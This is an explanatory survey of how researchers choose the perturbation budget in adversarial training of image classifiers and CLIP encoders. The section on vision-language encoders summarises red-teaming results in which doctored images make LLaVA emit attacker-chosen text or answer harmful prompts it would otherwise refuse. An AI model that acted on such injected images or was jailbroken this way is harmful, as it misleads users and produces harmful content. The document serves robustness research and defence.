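# Choosing the perturbation budget in adversarial training: robustness, visibility to people and computing cost

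## Adversarial examples, the perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. A classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. An attacker can often make it return the wrong label by adding a small, computed change to the picture, which is then called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, the developer makes such pictures while the network is still learning and teaches it to give them the same label as the originals. The developer has to choose a perturbation budget beforehand, written ε (epsilon), which limits how far the altered pictures may differ from the originals. Researchers disagree about how to set it. Some keep the changes too small for people to see, some deliberately allow visible changes, and some give each image its own budget.

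The changes can be tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved each colour value in a photograph by 0.007, which changed the category that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, assigned to it. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and 0.007 is about one step in that range after GoogLeNet converts the values to its own scale.

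Their explanation is mostly that small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average absolute value m. Changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by εmn. A picture has thousands of inputs, so this increase can be large even when ε is small.

The same idea gives a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The loss L is a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the picture shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering that value makes the loss go up. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every value by the whole budget at once:

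$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the picture, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the method was designed to be fast and doesn't look for the smallest change that would work.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of the undefended networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of FGSM pictures at ε = 0.25 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1). They then trained a similar network with half the weight on clean pictures and half on FGSM pictures, and the error fell to 17.9%. Networks trained instead on two kinds of random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM pictures, because random changes mostly cancel out and so rarely give the network anything hard to learn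 from.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

In the adversarial training objective, the inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the change δ, within the budget ε, that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights so that this worst loss is small on average over pictures and their labels. ε appears only under the maximum. For any fixed set of weights, a larger budget can only raise the worst loss or leave it unchanged, because every change that the smaller budget allowed is still available.

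If the worst loss on a picture is low enough, no change inside the budget can fool the network on that picture. Training can't guarantee this because it only approximates the worst loss. The developer attacks each batch of pictures, computes the loss on the attacked versions, and updates the weights as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem implies that this update reduces the worst-case loss when the functions are smooth and the attack finds the actual maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the support for the method is experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

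### The attack, step by step

The usual way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point inside the budget and then takes K small steps of size α:

$$x^{0} = x + u, \quad u \text{ random in } [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big), \quad t = 0, \dots, K-1$$

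The projection Π moves any colour value outside the budget back to the nearest edge. The result also has to be a valid image, so implementations clip values to the range 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2, in units of 1/255, and K = 7. Suppose a colour value is 120 in the original image, so the budget lets it lie anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose also that the random start puts it at 123 and that the gradient is positive at every step, meaning that raising the value raises the loss. The first step takes it to 125 and the second to 127. The third would take it to 129, which is outside the budget, so the projection puts it back at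 128, where it stays for the remaining four steps. If the gradient were negative at one of the steps, that step would lower the value by 2.

FGSM would also have taken the value from 120 to 128, but in one step. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step because thousands of other values have changed too, and the direction that raised the loss at the start may no longer raise it. A single step works well when the loss is close to linear across the whole budget and less well when it curves.

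To test how close PGD gets to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, and none was far higher than the rest. They took this as a sign that an attacker who uses only gradients won't find anything much better. This is decent evidence for the networks they studied, but the conclusion didn't hold for every defence that other researchers later proposed.

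### What ε measures, and what it leaves out

The subscript ∞ in the formula means that the size of a change is measured with the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one value goes up by 3 and another goes down by 4, the l-infinity size is 4 and the l2 size is 5. An l-infinity budget of 8 lets every colour value change by up to 8 at the same time. Papers write this budget as 8 when colour values run from 0 to 255, and as 8/255 or 0.031 when they run from 0 to 1.

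The largest l2 change that a given ε allows depends on the image's resolution. If all n colour values move by the full ε, the l2 size of the change is ε√n. At ε = 8/255, that is about 1.74 for a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values. For a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, it is about 12.2, seven times as much. In the weighted sum from earlier, the effect grows with n itself, so it would be 49 times as large for the bigger image if the weights kept the same average size, which they need not. A finding about training at 8/255 on thumbnails therefore doesn't automatically carry over to photographs.

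Neither norm measures what people see. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives the usual defence that they define the attacker's power exactly, even though they model perception imperfectly. An older experiment in *Image Quality Assessment* shows this imperfection. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, each tuned to a mean squared error of 210 and therefore to the same l2 distance from the original. The version with uniformly shifted brightness still looked good, while the blurred and heavily compressed ones looked clearly worse.

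Their alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images patch by patch, and equals 1 when the images are identical. The brightness-shifted boat scored 0.99 and the blurred one 0.71.

A later measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares images by how differently a trained neural network responds to them, with a lower score meaning the images are more alike. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) adjusted it to fit people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Even without this adjustment, distances between the internal responses of standard classification networks agreed with people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, against about 63% for both l2 and SSIM. People agreed with one another only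 73.9% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

The distortions in that study included blur, noise and compression, but not attacks. Using a neural network to judge adversarial examples is also awkward. Goodfellow and colleagues had already objected that distance inside a network can't track perception very well if the network can classify two pictures differently when they look the same to a person.

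### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image within a stated budget, ε. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) write the robust error as the ordinary error plus the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes.

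They built a training method on this split, called TRADES, with the loss

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

where f(x) is the model's prediction. The first term is for getting the clean image right. The second is for giving the attacked image the same prediction as the clean one, whatever that prediction is. In practice, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it, the second term is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

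Like ε, the factor 1/λ is adjustable, and it can greatly affect both robust and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Xing and colleagues kept ε at 0.031 and raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5. Robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. So when two models differ in robustness, the budget isn't necessarily the reason.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack used. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the loss it maximises. One CIFAR-10 model gave such extreme outputs that the computed gradient was zero for almost every colour value, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the outputs by a constant,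 which doesn't change the model's predictions, was enough to make the estimate of robust accuracy much more accurate.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest point where the predicted label changes, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the model repeatedly without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them it cut the reported robust accuracy by more than 10%. AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). It can't prove that a model is robust, because a better attack might succeed where it fails.

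### Two budgets and one choice

So far ε has stood for two different budgets. The training budget is the ε that the developer uses to make adversarial examples for the model to learn from. The test budget is the ε that an evaluator allows the attack on the finished model. The two can differ. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network at 8 and their MNIST network at 0.3 (of the full range from black to white), then attacked both at a series of other budgets. At test budgets below the training budget, each network was at least as accurate as at the training budget. Just above the training budget, the MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply.

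Whether a larger ε helps or hurts depends on whether ε is the test budget or the training budget. Raising the test budget against a finished model can only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, provided the attack is good enough to use the larger budget. Raising the training budget, which is the one someone has to choose, produces a different model that may do better or worse at any given test budget and on clean images.

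A larger budget requires the model to give the same answer over a larger set of altered images, which makes it more robust if it can do so, but the alterations are also easier to see. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the same trade-off from the attacker's side, where a larger ε makes a misclassification more likely and the change easier for a person to detect. A larger budget may also need an attack that takes more computation. With seven steps of size 2, a colour value that starts at 120 can rise no further than 134, so it could not reach the limit of 136 that ε = 16 allows. The developer would have to use bigger steps, which follow the loss less closely, or more steps, each of which requires another pass through the network.

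## The view that the budget should stay below what people can see

The usual starting point for choosing ε is human vision. For images, Mądry and colleagues chose the set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity", and they treated limiting the change to each colour value as a natural way to do that. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states the assumption that an adversarial example should look the same as the original to a person, so the attacker can make only small changes.

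Supporters of training within such a limit take the correct label for a photograph to be the one people would give it. They argue that if nobody can tell the altered picture from the original, people will give both the same label, so the original label is still correct. Adversarial training pushes the network to give the altered picture that label, which can't teach it anything false as long as the change is invisible.

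If the budget keeps the changes too small to see, nobody needs to check that each picture still matches its label. Once the changes are visible, the label may well still be correct, but someone would have to check, which isn't practical during training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and the attack makes a new version of each one on every pass, so a hundred passes would produce five million pictures to check.

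Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, add a reason that does not involve attackers. They discuss a popular view that the allowed changes are ones a good model should ignore. People already ignore them, so a model that learns to do the same should rely on the parts of the picture that people rely on. To see whether this happens, they plotted the gradient of the loss for each pixel, which shows where a small change would affect the loss most. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other features that a person would recognise for adversarially trained ones. This is the expected result, though it was judged by eye and they call their experiments on it exploratory.

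They also made some images with much larger budgets to show what the attack does when it is less constrained. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.125 of the full pixel range, or about 32/255. They write that changes this large could alter an image's true class, which would make training against them impossible.

### How 0.3, 8/255 and 4/255 became the usual values

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which are still the standard values. They didn't choose these values by measuring what people notice. The perceptual argument fits the MNIST value badly, because a change of 0.3 is about 76 brightness steps out of 255, enough to turn a black background visibly grey.

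The digits stay readable for a different reason. MNIST pictures are mostly pure black and pure white. With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel can rise to 0.3 at most and a white one can fall to 0.7 at most, so people can still tell which was which. At 0.5, both can become the same grey. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker with a larger budget than that can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could get right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) justify keeping 0.3 by the difficulty of the task rather than by what people can see. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, they say that MNIST is an easier task and so needs a larger budget.

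The CIFAR-10 budget could easily have been smaller. Tsipras and Mądry worked on both the 2017 and 2018 papers, and in the second the group kept 0.3 for MNIST but halved the CIFAR-10 budget to 4/255. For Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs they sorted into broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, they used 0.005, or about 1.3/255. They found that budgets of this size were enough to make a model rely on its most robust features, the effect they wanted to study. They also say that the right set of changes to allow depends on the domain.

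Other researchers mostly stayed with 8/255 for CIFAR-10. One likely cause is *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models whose most commonly reported table uses AutoAttack at 8/255 on that dataset. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues set the training budget to 8/255 for every dataset except MNIST. They therefore used the same budget for 32×32-pixel images from CIFAR-10 and a house-number dataset as for 224×224 images from a 50-class subset of ImageNet. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a new defence, also uses 8/255 for its attacks unless otherwise specified.

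The standard budget on ImageNet is 4/255. The RobustBench ranking for ImageNet uses it, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies four ImageNet models all trained at that value, along with 17 more from the ranking. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose, also tests at 4/255 on ImageNet, and at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

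Halving ε from 8/255 on CIFAR-10 thumbnails to 4/255 on ImageNet photographs makes sense if the aim is to keep the change hidden, but it doesn't make the two settings equivalent. At 4/255, the largest possible l2 change to a 224×224 colour image is about 6.1, three and a half times the 1.74 that 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image. The models in *VanillaBench* score about the same in both settings, with robust accuracy of 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 and 26% to 64% on ImageNet. So 4/255 on ImageNet is roughly as hard for current models as 8/255 is on CIFAR-10, although the two groups of models differ and the match may be partly luck.

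### Comparing models at a shared budget

Even if 8/255 is somewhat arbitrary, researchers have a good reason to all use the same number. Nobody can interpret a robust accuracy without knowing the test budget. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with the method of Mądry and colleagues and ran AutoAttack on it at several budgets. The network classified 49.6% of the pictures correctly at 4/255 and 28.4% at 8/255. A researcher who tested a new defence at 4/255 and compared the result with somebody else's score at 8/255 could report a large improvement even if the new defence was no better.

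*RobustBench* aims to provide one test that shows which training methods actually improve robustness, because robustness evaluation is error-prone. The differences between methods are often small, and a gain of a point or two over the previous best is informative only if both methods were tested against the same attack at the same ε.

Testing at a single shared budget can hide which classifier is more robust at other budgets. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) examined 22 robustness papers from three recent conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one budget. It shows that a comparison made at one budget may not hold at a slightly larger or smaller one, and recommends plotting robust accuracy over a range of budgets.

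Redgrave and Czajka's results contain a clear case of this. On photographs of 200 bird species, they trained one network with the method of Mądry and colleagues and another with TRADES, both at 8/255:

| Test budget | Method of Mądry and colleagues | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 27.8% | 39.7% |
| 2/255 | 22.2% | 27.9% |
| 4/255 | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| 8/255 | 4.6% | 1.1% |

Anyone who tested only at 8/255 would pick the first method. TRADES is far better at 1/255, where the changes are hardest to see.

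### The case for going below 8/255

Redgrave and Czajka argue that the small budgets in the table matter more. They reason that a person supervising the model can see why it got a visibly altered picture wrong and can throw the picture out. If the change is invisible, the operator sees an ordinary picture with a wrong answer and can't tell what caused the error. In their survey, people nearly always missed the smallest changes but usually spotted those at 8/255. They conclude that 8/255 may allow adversarial examples that are too easy to notice to count as successful attacks.

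Changes too small for people to see are strong enough to damage the accuracy of undefended models. On the bird photographs, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 0.15% at a test budget of 1/255. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, an ordinary network got 39% right at 1/255 but only 6.5% at 2/255. An attacker facing such a model has no reason to risk discovery by making a larger change.

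Redgrave and Czajka nevertheless trained all their own robust models at 8/255. This is consistent with their argument, because a budget of 8/255 includes the smaller changes too. But it also trains the model on changes that, by their argument, matter less, and larger training budgets tend to reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. Their argument gives more guidance on how to judge a finished model than on how to train one.

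*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion using detection software. It calls AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because even simple detection programs caught nearly all the altered pictures. Other attacks fooled the models about as often and were much harder to detect. Attacks that use gradients also seemed to become easier to detect as image resolution rose, so the paper doubts that rankings on CIFAR-10 carry over to realistic pictures. These results deserve less weight if the attacker knows about the detector, because a high detection rate against a standard attack doesn't rule out that such an attacker could find changes that fool both the detector and the classifier.

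### Budgets for vision-language encoders

The argument about hidden changes has most visibly affected models that combine images and text. CLIP is a network that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and gives a picture and a matching description similar embeddings. Vision-language models describe pictures or answer questions about them, and many, including LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder to process the pictures. Someone who makes this encoder robust can put it into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model.

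Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this with a method called FARE. For each picture x, the attack looks for an altered version z whose embedding is as far as possible from the one the original encoder gave to x:

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the encoder in training and φ_orig is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed. Training then reduces this distance. Because the formula contains no label, a small budget matters more here than it does for a classifier. A classifier only has to keep predicting "train" when the picture changes, but FARE trains the encoder to keep the whole embedding the same, including whatever it encodes about the colour of the train or the writing on its side. If the attack could visibly repaint the train, the encoder would learn to ignore the train's colour, which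 a user might ask about.

FARE was trained at 2/255 and at 4/255, both with PGD-10. The larger budget was chosen because it is standard for ImageNet, and the smaller one to keep more of the original CLIP encoder's performance. On clean images from 13 classification datasets that the encoder had not trained on, the original CLIP had an average accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 67.0% for FARE trained at 2/255 and 61.1% for FARE trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, average accuracy was 20.5% for the version trained at 2/255, 32.4% for the version trained at 4/255, and 0% for the original CLIP.

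Robust CLIP's main example of danger is a picture posted online that makes someone else's AI model produce the attacker's words. The paper tests attacks meant to make LLaVA output six sentences, including advice to sell stocks and an invitation to visit a link, using 25 pictures for each. It judges changes of 2/255 to be completely invisible, but says a user who looks closely might notice something at 4/255. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts worked at each budget. With the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, none worked at 2/255 and three worked at 4/255. With the one trained at 4/255, none worked at either budget.

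These were strong attacks of 10,000 steps each, and attacks of 500 steps succeeded much less often, so the zeros are fairly convincing. They suggest that a developer who wants to stop hidden attacks shouldn't train far below the limit of what people can see, because the training budget has to cover the largest change a user might overlook. A casual user can overlook a change of 4/255.

Later work has mostly kept these numbers. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tunes its encoders at 4/255. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also train at 4/255 with PGD-10 and test at 2/255 and 4/255. They say they kept the FARE settings to allow comparison. Their method beats FARE by 1.2 percentage points at 2/255 and 1.4 at 4/255 when both train on the same pictures,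 and using different budgets could easily have changed the results by more than that. Some tests use larger budgets, as in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), which attacks models with robust encoders at 4/255 and 8/255.

### Attackers who don't need to hide

One objection to this view is that real attackers can make changes people would notice. For example, they can rotate or warp a picture, and either can change colour values by far more than 8/255. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises this objection to the whole research programme. It says that Goodfellow and colleagues meant small-norm attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped a solution would carry over to other problems. The paper argues that the solutions haven't carried over, so researchers should either describe a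 realistic attacker bound by such a limit or give some other reason for studying small changes.

One argument for this view is that people can catch visible attacks. This holds for LLaVA users who come across a doctored picture and for the human operator Redgrave and Czajka describe. It fails when nobody looks at the pictures or when the person looking is the attacker. In jailbreaking, for example, users add a computed pattern to an image so that the model will comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and they don't care how strange the image looks.

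Schlarmann and colleagues also tested this, using budgets up to 64/255 and 40 harmful prompts. With the original encoder, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of the prompts with a clean picture, 24 at 16/255 and 36 at 64/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, the numbers were 13, 15 and 23. Training on nearly invisible changes gave a good deal of protection against plainly visible ones, though the protection was weakening by 64/255. They warn that they used only one attack and may have overestimated the robustness.

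The other answer doesn't claim that ε describes real attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) admits that a limit on the norm is a poor match for real threats. It defends the limit because it is well defined and because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. The second reason is straightforward if the realistic attacker can do everything the small-budget attacker can. It is weaker for someone who puts stickers on a road sign, because that person doesn't control each colour value that reaches the camera and may be unable to produce the small computed change.

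According to this defence, a model must pass the small-ε test to be secure, but passing doesn't prove that it is. That is a sound reason to keep 8/255 or 4/255 as a test budget, but not a reason to train at the same value. A developer who expects visible attacks could accept the test and still train with a larger ε.

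## The view that the budget should exceed what people can see

Some researchers train on visible changes because attackers can make them. An altered photograph of a frog may look blotchy and still plainly show a frog, and a classifier that labels it "deer" is wrong even if people can see the alteration. People easily recognize what such pictures show. On this view, a robust model should too, so the training budget should extend beyond the limit of visibility.

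### What real attackers can change

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to do. The most restricted attacker must make a change that nobody can detect. Others need only preserve the content, avoid looking suspicious or deliver some message, and a few face no restriction.

Most of their realistic cases involve attackers with a lot of freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past software that recognises copyrighted video, but the viewers will put up with odd cropping or a thick border. A spammer can design an image from scratch to carry an advertisement past a filter, so there is no original for it to resemble. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

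In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system whose attacker needed the change to be undetectable, and didn't find a convincing one. Subtlety often helps, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't manage it can usually make a bigger change instead. For example, knocking over a stop sign is easier than subtly altering it so that self-driving cars misread it, and requires no knowledge of machine learning, yet researchers often use the altered sign to motivate their work. A later attack by Schlarmann and colleagues, which aimed doctored pictures at LLaVA users, is a better case for invisibility because it depends on the user not noticing the change.

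Even an attacker who needs to hide the changes may be able to make them larger than the standard budgets allow. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a paper on attacking models that read ballots, treats changes under 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen but changes of 16/255 as unnoticeable in the physical world.

These cases are good evidence against assuming that attacks will be invisible, but weaker evidence for a larger ε. Gilmer and colleagues write that increasing ε "does not provide a solution". Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet for most pictures it is a large change under any of the usual norms. Other changes of the same size are obvious, as the distorted boat photographs showed.

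They demonstrated the problem on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with ε = 0.3. Their attack left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone and changed the rest of the background without limit. A person could still read the digits, but the network got none of them right. A budget large enough to include these changes would also include pictures of other digits, so no choice of ε could have fixed this. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

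In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) keep the norm despite these problems, partly because finding a measure that matches human perception may be as hard as building a network that sees as people do. On CIFAR-10, they treat changes of 8/255 as invisible and aim for robustness at 16/255, where some altered pictures look unchanged and others look partly like something else. They don't aim for 32/255, because changes of that size often turn the picture into something else entirely.

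How much a larger budget helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker knows. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested attacks that have no access to the model's weights, and found that raising their budget significantly did not make the robustness of adversarially trained models collapse. Only the TREMBA attack's success rate rose over 30% at extremely large budgets. Against such attacks, a model trained at the usual budget may be good enough.

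### Training slightly above the test budget

A developer who cares only about invisible attacks might still want to train on visible changes, because a model trained at 12/255 could withstand an attack of 8/255 better than a model trained at 8/255.

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image classifier, at every whole-number budget from 0 to 12 (in units of 1/255), and attacked each of the 13 models with PGD-20 at a range of test budgets. The table gives the robust accuracy of the model trained at the test budget, the best model, and the model trained at 12/255.

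| Test budget | Trained at the test budget | Best model | Trained at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.9% | 79.1% (trained at 4/255) | 71.0% |
| 4/255 | 65.5% | 68.5% (trained at 8/255) | 65.2% |
| 6/255 | 55.6% | 59.1% (trained at 10/255) | 59.0% |
| 8/255 | 48.8% | 52.5% (trained at 12/255) | 52.5% |

The best training budget was always larger than the test budget, but it was not always the largest one tested. Against an attack of 2/255, the model trained at 12/255 did eight points worse than the one trained at 4/255. Against 8/255, the best training budget may be higher than 12/255, the largest tested. A wider network, trained only at even-numbered budgets, did best against 8/255 when trained at 10/255.

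Sridhar and colleagues call their recommendation "overdesigning". The developer decides which attack budget the final model has to withstand, then trains several candidates at gradually larger budgets until the error on held-out pictures under that attack begins to rise.

They also report that larger budgets lowered accuracy on pictures with ordinary damage such as noise or bad weather. The ResNet-18 models averaged 82.0% on these pictures when trained at 2/255, 75.5% at 8/255 and 69.4% at 12/255. A smaller budget therefore suits a developer who worries more about such damage than about attackers.

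Overdesigning appears to lower clean accuracy only slightly, from 84.6% for the model trained at 8/255 to 83.5% for the one trained at 12/255. But the 83.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. An attack of 2/255 lowered the 12/255 model's accuracy by 12.5 points, while each further 2/255 lowered it by only six or seven. If the first 2/255 had lowered accuracy by about as much as the later steps did, clean accuracy would have been around 77%.

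Later work also found a larger loss of clean accuracy and a smaller gain in robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) raised the training budget to 10/255 in two recent training methods after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end of training, accuracy under AutoAttack was about 0.4 points higher for both methods, and clean accuracy was more than three points lower. The set-up differs from that of Sridhar and colleagues, who used the larger budget from the start, but AutoAttack is a harder test than PGD-20. Training with a budget slightly above the test budget probably improves robustness a little, but by less than the four points in the last row of the table.

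### Why raising ε is not enough on its own

Training can stall at larger budgets. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* that when they trained from random weights on MNIST with a budget above about 0.35, the loss on attacked pictures hardly fell, even on the training set. Changing the architecture, optimiser or attack settings made little difference.

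Starting from a model that was already robust to smaller changes did. For CIFAR-10 they took a network adversarially trained at 8/255 and trained it for just five more passes over the data at 16/255 or 32/255. Starting from an ordinary, undefended network didn't work. They then attacked the results with 200-step PGD:

| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
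| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Raising the budget to 16/255 increased robustness at that budget by 14 points and reduced clean accuracy by 12 points. Raising it further to 32/255 made the model misclassify two thirds of unaltered pictures.

Shaeiri and colleagues investigated why the starting weights mattered by measuring the loss along the straight line from those weights to the final ones. With random starting weights, the loss along this line was bowl-shaped for small budgets but not for large ones, so following the slope downhill might not lead to good weights. When training started from an already robust network, the loss was close to bowl-shaped even for a large budget.

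They also tried raising ε gradually during training, which worked about as well on MNIST. However, *FrameShield* (2025) tried the gradual schedule on a model that detects unusual events in video and found no significant improvement over a fixed budget. Training was already unstable at 1/255 and 2/255, which are small budgets for CIFAR-10, so the final version used 0.5/255.

A model that trains successfully at a large budget may still learn the wrong thing. Addepalli and colleagues give the example of a picture of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255. Ordinary adversarial training still requires the network to classify it confidently as a frog, but also to classify other pictures with the same deer-like features as deer. They attribute the large drop in clean accuracy when standard methods train at 16/255 to the conflict between these requirements.

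*Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point by dividing the training loss on attacked pictures into two parts, one from pictures whose labels are still correct and one from pictures whose labels no longer are. The second part acts like wrong labels in the training data, and it grows with ε.

Their remedy is to run the attack as usual and then shrink the change wherever it damages the content:

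$$x_{\text{cal}} = x + M \odot \delta$$

Here δ is the change that the attack found, and the mask M multiplies each pixel of δ by a number between 0 and 1. A small second network produces the mask. It is trained to keep the classifier's response close to its response to the full attack, while still letting the classifier recognise the original class. On MNIST, the masks were low on the digit and high on the background, so the change remained mostly where it didn't affect what a person would read.

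This allowed Huang and colleagues to train on MNIST at 0.4, where their ordinary adversarial training failed. Under a 100-step attack at a test budget of 0.3, the better of their two versions scored 96.2% when trained at 0.4 and 95.0% when trained at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy kept rising as they increased the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255, but the sum of robust and clean accuracy fell slightly. The method's weakness is that the mask depends on the classifier's own prediction of whether a picture still belongs to its class, so the mask will be wrong when that prediction is wrong.

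*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) also reports successful training at larger budgets. It uses a simpler method that stops the attack early, once the model misclassifies the altered picture, so most training pictures stay well inside the budget.

### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

The most developed attempt to train with perturbations large enough for people to see is Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, by Addepalli and colleagues. The "oracle" is a person looking at the altered picture. Ideally, the model's answer would stay the same when the person's would, change when the person's would, and be unconstrained when the picture no longer shows anything definite. Asking people about millions of training pictures is impractical, so the method uses two kinds of attack, each likely to produce one kind of picture.

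On CIFAR-10, training lasts 110 passes over the data. The budget stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then rises linearly to its maximum of 16/255 on the last pass. Up to a budget of 12/255, the method is ordinary adversarial training that combines the TRADES loss with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Before each update, AWP briefly moves the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss, so that the final model depends less on the weights' exact values.

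From 12/255 onwards, training alternates between two kinds of batch. In one, the attack maximises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second penalises changes that make the picture look different according to LPIPS, a perceptual measure based on a network's internal responses. The attack therefore searches for a change that fools the model but leaves the frog looking like a frog, and the model is trained to make the same prediction for the changed picture as for the clean one. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over this last quarter of training.

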